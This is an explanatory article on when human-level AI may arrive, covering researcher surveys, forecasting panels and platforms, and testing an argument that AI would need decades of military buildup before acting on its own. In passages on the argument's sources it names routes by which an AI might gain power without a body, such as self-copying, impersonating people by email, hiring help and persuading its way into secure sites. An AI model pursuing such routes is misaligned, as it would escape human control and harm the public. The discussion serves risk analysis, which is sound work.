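# When human-level AI might arrive, and whether it would need decades of military buildup before it could act for itself

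## What is being forecast, and the argument that AI would need a military buildup

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. Researchers have been guessing when it will arrive since the field began in the 1950s. Today the guesses come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting panels, measurements of what existing systems can do, and models that extrapolate from those measurements. Governments and employers want a date so they can plan. Some researchers want one because they think a system this capable might pursue its own goals at people's expense.

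Whether human-level AI could act for itself is a separate question from when it will arrive. A program could match the best human lawyers, physicists and military planners, yet run on one computer with no network connection and only answer typed questions. It would have no hands and no bank account. One might infer that human-level AI would stay harmless for decades after its arrival, because somebody would first have to give it the means to act through a slow military or industrial programme. Anyone who accepts that inference can expect human-level AI in five years and stay calm. But if the inference is wrong, even a date fifty years off may be little comfort, should the world by then be full of machines that an AI could run.

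### Milestones and the dates that go with them

A forecast date means little without knowing which milestone it refers to. The research group AI Impacts uses two in its surveys of AI researchers: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a narrower one, the automated coder. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, uses a much more demanding one, self-sufficient AI. The job of rewiring an old house shows how much these milestones differ.

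| Milestone | What has to be true | Rewiring an old house |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | AI can do about the full range of mental work people do, at least as well as they do | AI finds the fault, plans the circuits and checks the plan against the regulations; a person may still pull the cable |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | A machine also lifts the floorboards and pulls the cable, for less than an electrician costs |
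| FAOL | Machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Machines can do the electrician's whole job, from the first quote to the emergency call at night |
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No bearing on the job |
| Self-sufficient AI | AI has factories, mines, power plants and robots with which it could maintain and expand itself without human labour | Machines also make the cable and mine the copper |

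The rows differ mostly in how much physical work they require. An AI that can trace a wiring fault from a description and some photographs could arrive years before a robot that can crawl through an attic for less than an electrician's wage, so a forecaster can give an early date for human-level AI and a late one for HLMI without contradiction. Surveyed researchers have put FAOL decades after HLMI, even though it should follow soon after, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. This gap suggests how much the wording of a question can affect the answers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most common label, has no agreed definition, so a date for AGI is useful only if the speaker also defines the term.

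Some of the clearest examples date from 2011 to 2013, when Alexander Kruel, who posted on the discussion site LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed questions about AI and its risks to academics and other researchers and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the posts and the questions. Donald Loveland, who worked on automated theorem proving, told Kruel that a machine might pass the simplest form of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human by conversation, in about 20 years. For "full functional replacements" for humans, he gave more than 100 years at 50% likelihood and 200 years at 90%. Leo Pape, a researcher at the Swiss institute IDSIA, took human-level intelligence to mean a machine with a body and expected it to take at least several hundred years. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, used his own test, which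 was whether machines could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, and gave a 50% chance of that by 2050. Kruel first asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", but later asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which leaves out bodies and most jobs.

Kruel asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI, a format that has since become common. Such a forecast is called a timeline, and the 50% year is the forecaster's median. Michael Littman, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward), answered 2050, 2062 and 2112, assuming no global catastrophe. His median was therefore 2062, with a 10% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2112. A group's median is usually the middle of its members' answers.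 Some groups consist of superforecasters, people whom organisers selected for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasts based on measurement also use the terms "time horizon" and "doubling time". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The doubling time is how long a growing quantity, such as that horizon, takes to double.

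### Three senses of agency

"Agency" causes as much confusion as "human-level". People use the word for at least three properties, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

Autonomy means pursuing a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. A coding program is autonomous if someone can ask it to fix a bug and it then reads the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries something else when they fail.

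Authority means that people have given the system permission and access to act on accounts, money, machines or weapons. A customer-service program has authority when its operator lets it pay refunds from the company's account, even if the program isn't very intelligent.

Physical power is control of machines that can move, build, defend or destroy things. Software that steers a delivery robot along a pavement has a little of it.

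Intelligence guarantees none of these. The isolated program that answers typed questions is very intelligent but has no authority or physical power. Nor does physical power require much intelligence, since a missile's guidance system has hardly any. Authority is harder to separate from physical power because it can substitute for it. A program that can pay people and send them instructions can hire somebody to move the chair.

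### The buildup argument, premise by premise

The case for decades of safety after human-level AI arrives runs as follows.

1. Intelligence alone gives a machine no power to act.
2. People would have to grant that power deliberately.
3. The power that matters is physical force.
4. Building machines that wield such force, and putting AI in charge of them, takes decades, and outsiders would see it happening.

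Therefore human-level AI, even if it came soon, would leave decades before AI could threaten anyone by its own action.

Breaking the claim up this way follows advice from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He found it useful to ask about better-defined events that could lead, in sequence, to an AI catastrophe before trying to predict the catastrophe itself. The approach also suits an argument for safety, because a person can accept one step and doubt the next.

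The conclusion covers only what an AI could do "by its own action". It leaves out people who use AI as a weapon or a tool, so it is no reason to worry less about a government or a criminal with a capable system. It also doesn't depend on what an AI would want. If the premises hold, even a hostile AI would lack the means to act on its hostility. The argument therefore differs from the more familiar reassurance that machines will have no ambitions unless engineers put them there.

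Read literally, premise 1 is close to a truism, because a program with no outputs does nothing. It is less informative about real systems, since nobody builds such a program. People disagree more about how much intelligence helps a system gain power from whatever small access it starts with. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, an interview from August 2019, the computer scientist Ernest Davis listed the relationship between greater intelligence and greater power among his disagreements with Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, three prominent writers on AI risk.

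Premise 2 depends on the word "deliberately". A parliament that votes to put an AI in command of an air force acts deliberately. But if ten thousand companies each let a program approve slightly larger payments than last year, they may together give AI a great deal of authority without anyone having decided on the total. If AI gains power this way, there is no single moment when people could refuse it.

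Premise 3 matters most because it makes military power a requirement. If money, persuasion or access to computer networks would be enough, the conclusion would fail even if premise 4 were true and robot armies took forty years to build. An error in premise 4 would matter less. If the buildup took eight years instead of the assumed thirty, the safe period would shrink to eight years, but the rest of the reasoning would hold.

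Premise 4 also hides an assumption about when the clock starts. Let *H* be the year in which human-level AI arrives, *S* the year in which the necessary building begins, and *D* the number of years it takes. The safe period is then

*S* + *D* − *H*,

or zero if that comes out negative. The argument gets its decades by setting *S* equal to *H*, as though nobody would start on the robots until the AI was ready. If armies and manufacturers began twenty years before human-level AI arrived, and the whole job takes thirty, ten years remain. *D* may not be a fixed number either, because human-level AI could do much of the engineering. Anyone defending the argument therefore has to show that the building is slow, that it will start late, and that AI would not speed it up much.

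### Where the argument comes from

The four-step version of the argument is a reconstruction and does not come from any named author. Its parts are familiar, though, and several appear in the Kruel interviews.

Pat Hayes, an AI researcher, came nearest to this argument. He told Kruel that a super-intelligent question-answering system would be like an unworldly scholar who wants only to be left alone to think. It would have no lust for power unless someone deliberately built one that did, and if it somehow came to want large changes in the world, it would lack the means to make them. Those claims match the first premise and roughly the second. He also came close to the third when he said that nanotechnology could change the physical environment on a large scale and that AI posed no such threat. But Hayes gave no period of safety, because he thought the danger would never begin. He put the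 probability of human extinction from badly made AI at zero, and he refused to date human-level intelligence because he considered intelligence too many-sided to have levels.

Others made only one part of the argument. John Tromp, who studies algorithms and board games, saw little risk as long as computers only assisted the people in control, but more risk as people handed over industrial, medical and economic processes to them. This is premise 2 without the deliberate decision. Michael Dyer, whose research was on language understanding, thought a robot that does not copy itself was probably not very dangerous, "leaving out robots for warfare". He thought people could shut down a robot factory while they controlled the energy and materials it needs, and that the serious trouble would start when robots could build new factories and hold on to the resources. He still regarded the loss of human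 dominance as certain in the long run.

Brandon Rohrer, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, and Littman were also unworried, but neither gave reasons that closely fit the buildup argument. Rohrer's dates for human-level AI were 2032, 2052 and 2072, and he put the chance of extinction from badly made AI below 1%. He did not explain his answers and said they were guesses with no scientific defence. Littman put the chance of extinction at practically zero. He did not believe that a human-level system could make itself vastly more intelligent in hours or days, and gave a 1% chance of it doing so within five years, because he thought intelligence grows through experiments in the real world, which take time.

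Rohrer's and Littman's remarks both put progress in the physical world before human-level AI. Rohrer named as a likely milestone a robot that learns from experience in a complex, unstructured environment, and thought human-level AI might follow perhaps 20 years later. If Littman is right that intelligence depends on experiment, a system would need some way of acting on the world to reach human level. Pape even made having a body part of the definition. The buildup argument instead puts the slow physical stage after human-level AI. Adding decades of robotics to a late date from a forecaster who has already allowed for them would count those years twice.

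Littman's outlook changed little. In *Conversation with Michael Littman*, jefftk (2017) reports that Littman thought machines as smart as people would probably arrive eventually, but were very far off. In *Why AI isn’t as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), a podcast episode from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), he said that people are in charge and that programs are "not in charge, they're programs". As a statement about who holds authority, this is the same as premise 2. It doesn't address what happens once people give some of that authority away.

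Two of Kruel's other respondents thought that they would. Peter Gacs, a theorist of computation, said that people were already yielding decisions to smart machines day by day, because doing so sometimes gave them a competitive advantage, and he saw no way to regulate such a gradual process. He illustrated it with a parable he had made up almost forty years earlier, in which the United States and the Soviet Union go to war and each asks its computer what to do. The American machine recommends dropping the first bomb on the Pentagon, and the Soviet one recommends the Kremlin. The Americans ignore the advice, the Soviets obey, and the Soviets win, because the advice was correct on both sides. From then on the machines rule, without having needed an army of their own, because commanders have learned to trust them.

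Laurent Orseau, who works on artificial general intelligence, argued that an AI could become much more powerful than humanity without being more intelligent, since it could copy itself, restore itself from backups, send emails in anyone's name and talk its way into secure sites. The safest design he could think of was a system that answers questions and may take no other action, not even asking a question back. He doubted that such a system could learn enough on its own to become as capable as its makers would like. If he is right, developers who want human-level AI have a reason to give it some freedom to act early on.

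The fourth premise has the least support in these interviews. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a related claim in October 2025, when he told Luisa Rodriguez that war too fast for human thought was decades away. He also expected incentives for speed to eventually push people out of the decisions, which is hard to reconcile with premise 2.

### How surveys of scepticism classify the objections

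Two catalogues of objections to worrying about AI, both by people who argue against the sceptics, contain close versions of each premise. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts the objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical group includes "AI doesn't have a Body and so can't Hurt Us", which combines premises 1 and 3. He replies that a system with simple internet access could affect the world through hired help, digital currencies, connected devices or even DNA synthesis. The same group includes the claim that AI can be just a tool that assists people and never acts independently. Yampolskiy answers that the line between tool and independent agent is fuzzy and will shift as the tool gains abilities. The closest match to premise 2, "We will never willingly surrender control to machines", appears only in a list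 of objections that he leaves for later work.

Each of these replies is a sentence or two long. The reply about bodies lists ways a program might act, which is enough to show that lacking a body does not by itself make a system harmless. It does not show how much a program could do in those ways before people noticed and stopped it. A defender of premise 3 could accept every item on the list and still say that none of them would win a fight against a state.

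The entry closest to premise 4 is the claim, in the priorities group, that a "soft takeoff" is more likely and will leave time to prepare. A soft takeoff is a slow passage from AGI to intelligence far beyond human level. Yampolskiy replies that nobody knows the speed and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. His reply is an argument for precaution and doesn't show which speed is more likely. Takeoff speed is also a different delay from the one in premise 4. An AI could become vastly more intelligent within a month and still have to wait for someone to build the factories, or it could improve slowly in a world where the robots were already working.

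In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", so their categories already treat the objections as errors. They put claims that the danger is too distant to matter under "Crux of Time Illusion". These include Littman's remark, cited to a Kruel interview, that massive superhuman intelligence will come through changes in society's social, physical and intellectual fabric, which take time. This is the closest any of these researchers comes to premise 4, though Littman was describing how superhuman intelligence would develop and did not mention armies. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy accept most of his point but question the slow timescale he implies. They add that even a soft takeoff could last only ten or twenty years, a short time for institutions that have to prepare for it.

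Yampolskiy's 2021 taxonomy of objections does not include a military buildup. Its objections about time are mostly about how long AI will take to become intelligent, and its objection about bodies treats the lack of one as permanent. The buildup argument combines the two by treating the body as something people would have to build, on a separate schedule from the development of intelligence.

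## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels

Kruel wrote to researchers one at a time and published whatever replies he received. AI Impacts has put similar questions to researchers who published in a fixed list of leading AI venues four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Press accounts tend to quote a single forecast year from each survey. Getting that year from the researchers' answers takes a good deal of processing, and some of the choices involved move it by decades.

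### From the invitation to the headline year

For the first two rounds, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Since 2023 it has drawn on five conferences and a journal. For the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the previous year's papers and found 18,459 working email addresses. They kept the invitation vague about the topic to avoid attracting people with strong views on it. In a trial, they offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. The paid group responded much more often, so they offered everyone the money. In total, 2,778 people took part, or 15%.

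AI Impacts puts most questions to only a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. For HLMI, it tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption and to judge whether machines could do the work, even if no one would choose to use them.

AI Impacts randomly assigns each researcher one of two versions of its question about when HLMI will arrive. Some researchers give the number of years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed probabilities), and others give the chance that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years (fixed years). The two versions produce different forecasts, although logically they should not. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years away (2057) with fixed years. Earlier rounds showed the same pattern. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so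 they weight the two equally.

Either way, each researcher supplies three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them, which gives a smooth curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. It then averages everyone's curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the chance of HLMI by year *t* on researcher *i*'s curve, the group's curve is

*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*,

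and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

The headline date can therefore differ from the middle researcher's date. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2050 at 90%, 60% and 0%. The average is 50%, so 2050 becomes the group's date, although two of the three think HLMI will probably arrive sooner and the third rules it out by then.

Averaging the years directly would not give a useful estimate, because some people answer "never", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years. Using the raw 2023 answers, Adamczewski (2024) found in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the plain average wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

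Adamczewski also found that the fitted curves sometimes misrepresent individual researchers' answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a researcher's points exactly but often misses the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. The group's combined dates hardly changed when he switched to curves that pass through all three points. They changed more when he used the median probability for each year instead of the mean, though he has very little confidence that this is an improvement.

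### Four rounds of answers

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' paper on the fourth round, came out in September 2026, although the answers date from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

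| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059 as the HLMI date for that year, and small corrections to the data later made it 2060. The FAOL date for 2016 comes from *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a prediction-market question that cites an appendix to the 2023 paper. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reports a simpler statistic, the median answers for FAOL, which were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

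The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in about fourteen months. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also sampled from more venues, but this does not explain the change, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that sample answered much like everyone else.

It is less obvious what respondents learned from them. AI Impacts also asks about narrower tasks, and 32 of these appeared in both rounds. Their predicted dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had little room to move earlier. Still, the contrast suggests that part of the thirteen-year shift came from a change of mood about AI in general.

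### Why HLMI and FAOL come out decades apart

By their definitions, HLMI and FAOL should arrive at about the same time. In 2023 they came out 69 years apart.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, so averaging did not create it. In Adamczewski's tables, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years gave a median of 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for a 50% chance of FAOL. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 30% for HLMI within 20 years and 2% for FAOL. AI Impacts put the HLMI and FAOL questions to different random subsets, so few if any individuals contradicted themselves. But random samples of the same profession should not give probabilities that differ by a factor of fifteen for nearly the same event.

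Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause but list several candidates. One is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues undisturbed, so some respondents may have expected a war or another disaster to delay FAOL. This can't be the main reason, because to lower 30% to 2%, respondents would have to think such a disaster more than 90% likely within 20 years.

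Another possible explanation is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The survey contains some evidence against this. Before the FAOL question, AI Impacts asked people to name an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56) and management (49). If respondents had been thinking of physical work, one would expect more of them to have named manual jobs.

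The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Respondents reached the FAOL question only after dating the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after thinking of a job they expected to be automated last. The HLMI question didn't prompt them to think of the hardest task, so some may have read "every task" as "most of the tasks I can think of". If so, 2047 is a date for something weaker than HLMI as defined, and perhaps closer to what most people mean by human-level AI. Respondents may also have ignored the instruction and dated FAOL by when employers would actually replace people.

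The gap makes it hard to take a date from these surveys. The choice between two wordings moves the answer by 69 years, and the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities moves the HLMI answer by 17. Both effects are much larger than the five-year difference between the 2023 and 2024 HLMI dates. Comparisons between rounds are more reliable, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost the same, so any distortion it causes should be similar each time. Both dates have moved earlier in each round since 2022, and it is reasonable to believe that researchers' expectations have shortened, even if the years themselves are unreliable.

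Adamczewski merges the answers to the two questions, which gives a 50% date of 2073. He notes that the HLMI date, which is earlier, has had far more publicity than the FAOL one. The merged figure corrects for that, but it is a compromise between two sets of answers that cannot both be right, and he advises against quoting it alone. He prefers to say that surveyed experts think full automation is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. These figures still don't show how much the experts disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave a chance above 60%.

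### Physical work and autonomy

The AI Impacts surveys also help answer the second question, whether human-level AI would lack the means to act. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) already includes physical work, such as building robots, so adding thirty years for a robotics programme to the HLMI date would count that work twice.

Some of the narrower tasks are physical too. Such a task counts as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that AI would be able to fold laundry within ten years, and the same odds that it could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17. They gave 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper and 22 for proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. So they expected AI to be able to wire a house a few years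 before it could do the hardest mental work, not decades after. Building an industry of such robots would take much more than getting one to work in a laboratory, and the survey did not ask about that.

Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could, without help, build a payment-processing website from scratch or download a language model and adapt it. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely at least some leading systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below even odds.

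The timing questions don't cover whether an AI would have the authority to act, because respondents must disregard adoption. A machine could meet the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) even if no one had given it access to a bank account.

AI Impacts also asks about catastrophe. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A broader question, about any AI advance causing such an outcome, had a median answer of 5% in 2023 and, as Portfolio reports, 10% in 2024. These answers don't settle the buildup argument, because someone who accepted all four premises could still answer 10% if they expected the buildup to happen eventually.

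Respondents also estimated how soon technological progress would speed up after HLMI, which affects how long a military buildup would take. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that progress worldwide would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Both figures have been the same since 2016. Most respondents, then, did not expect an immediate acceleration, but few would assume that decades of engineering after HLMI would go at today's pace.

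### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and a sample of the public. The institute can ask the same people again, which AI Impacts cannot do because it uses a fresh sample each time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

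The definition of AGI in that wave is unusually precise. There has to be an AI system on the market that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, measured by how people performed in 2025. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

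A footnote in the same document gives a looser version, which requires a commercial system to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that excelled at almost everything but was very bad at air traffic control, for example, would meet this looser version but not the stricter one.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it happens by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

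People often quote these years without the condition that AGI arrives this century. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80% and, if it happens, gives a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This is rough, since the medians of two separate questions need not belong to the same person, but it shows that the panel's overall 50% date is later than the one in the headlines.

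The panelists were also forecasting whether more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than whether it would exist. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The average expert answered 23%, but the institute reported the answers as if they gave the probability of that scenario. After a reader who posts as titotal objected, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*. The gap between panelists' agreement and the event itself is smaller for AGI, since a clear case ought to persuade a majority, but people can argue for years over whether AI meets the "every occupation" condition.

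The LEAP experts put AGI at 2050, eight years later than the 2042 date for HLMI in the last AI Impacts round, even though they answered more than a year after that round and LEAP's AGI looks easier than HLMI in two ways. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, and it lets the system cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper. Other parts of the definition make AGI harder to reach. The system has to be on sale, it has to beat the 90th percentile, and a majority has to agree. The panel is also a different mix of people. And if respondents do read "every task" in the HLMI question generously, a definition that spells out what "every" means would produce later dates, as the FAOL question does.

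### Whether today's methods are enough

The institute also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but left the answers out of its summary. Other surveys have asked about one possible factor, whether current approaches to building AI can produce AGI at all. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, included a survey of 475 people in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Scaling up means building larger models with more data and computing power.

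The 76% may not all expect AGI to be far off. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports a more recent survey of 103 researchers, conducted in October 2026 by the news outlet Cybernews. The survey defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Some 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. But 22% said that it already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. These three groups add up to 66%, so at least 18% of the sample must think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is already here or no more than five years away. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon.

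The poll had only 103 respondents, so its exact percentages deserve little weight. Its definition of AGI is more interesting. It requires AI to handle a wide range of tasks, and more than a fifth of respondents thought AGI in this sense had already arrived. A few months earlier, the LEAP experts had put AGI in the middle of the century, using a definition that requires AI to handle every non-physical occupation.

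### Who answers, and how much they know about the future

Between 85% and 90% of the invited researchers did not reply, so those who did may be unusual. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey might be biased towards alarm. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered objections of this kind in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Those who had given the subject little or no thought gave the same median probability of extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. This is a good reply to the complaint, which was about risk, but it is weaker evidence that the forecast dates are unbiased.

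The known imbalances in who responded mostly make the survey's forecast dates later. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than people from other regions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), the journal version of the 2023 paper, found that most groups responded at similar rates, so a correction for these imbalances would be small.

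A gap that may matter more is at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names. Their researchers are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, as Portfolio notes. These researchers see new systems first, but they also work for companies that gain from the belief that AGI is close, and the heads of those companies expect much faster progress than the median LEAP expert does. Including more of these researchers would probably make the forecast dates earlier, but it isn't clear that it would make them more accurate.

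Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers could forecast badly, because knowing how to build AI is a different skill from predicting when something will be built. Grace and colleagues cite research showing that subject experts often forecast badly, and say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no special talent for it. Individual errors cancel out in a large average, which is the usual defence of such surveys, but only if the errors are independent. When a change of wording shifts a whole group's answers by decades, the group shares the error, and adding more respondents does not remove it. LEAP's superforecasters do have a record of accurate forecasting, but on questions that resolved within a few years at most.

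The surveys are still good evidence of the range of informed opinion. That range is wide enough to rule out some popular claims, such as that AI researchers as a group think human-level AI is centuries away, or that they agree it is imminent.

They also show only what respondents thought when they were asked. The 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and the HLMI date had moved by thirteen years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Even LEAP, which surveys its panel every month, has trouble keeping up with new models. In wave 8, the median expert predicted that the best AI model would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, a new model was measured at 3.1 hours.

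## Forecasts by platforms and prominent individuals, and how earlier ones turned out

A survey takes months to run and publish, but users of a forecasting website can change their answers the day a new model comes out. On Metaculus, one of the best-known of these sites, users assign probabilities across possible dates, and the site combines their answers into a community forecast. On 26 October 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" AI system. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second.

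Neither milestone is the same as human-level AI. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) defines the weaker one. A single program must pass a simple typed Turing test, score 90% on a test of common-sense reading, match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play.

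The tests for the first general system are harder. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies a question from another forecasting site, quotes one of them, a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send the AI images and audio and try to expose it as a machine. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists others, including expertise in various subjects and enough robotic skill to assemble a car (a scale model, according to the full question) from a demonstration or written instructions. An AI that could do every desk job would therefore fail if it could not operate a robot hand.

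Somebody also has to test the system and announce the result. For the weaker question, the date by which the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance was 23 September 2026, already a month in the past. Some users may have thought an existing system would pass if anyone ran the tests, and others may not have updated their answers.

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for first general AI |
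|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The weaker question's median fell from about 2050 to 2026 in the years after it opened, according to The Decoder, and then began to move later. On Metaculus, it moved back fourteen months in ten months, from April 2027 in August 2025 to June 2028 in June 2026. By October 2026 most of that delay had gone. The median for the harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), also moved later and then returned. It was about five years away in February 2025, and in October 2026 it was in the same year, which was by then four years away.

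Individual forecasters moved their dates earlier or later at about the same times as the site did. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, tracks fifteen forecasts. They include FutureSearch's own, Metaculus's, and those of people such as Yoshua Bengio, Ajeya Cotra and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. FutureSearch treats them all as forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though it admits that this definition fits some of them only loosely. Most of the forecasters moved to earlier dates between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved later, and only Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

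80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains the 2025 delay. AI companies had trained models by trial and error on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and people in the industry hoped the skill would spread to messier work. During the year, it became clear that it was spreading less than they had hoped.

FutureSearch's forecaster says he can more or less guess which way his next revision will go. He points out that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next month has a reason to choose it now. So many people moved their dates together that it also suggests they were reacting to the same few model releases, and perhaps to one another, so fifteen forecasts provide much less evidence than fifteen independent ones would.

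Metaculus users also give an 11% chance that the developers of the first AGI will be part of a government project and an 87% chance that they will be part of a for-profit company. Only about a hundred people answered each of the two questions, and neither covers what armed forces might do with the system afterwards.

### What named people predict, and what they have at stake

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast about as often as Metaculus users have. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030, and in August he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that he expected it in 2028 or 2029. He also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the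 subject more seriously.

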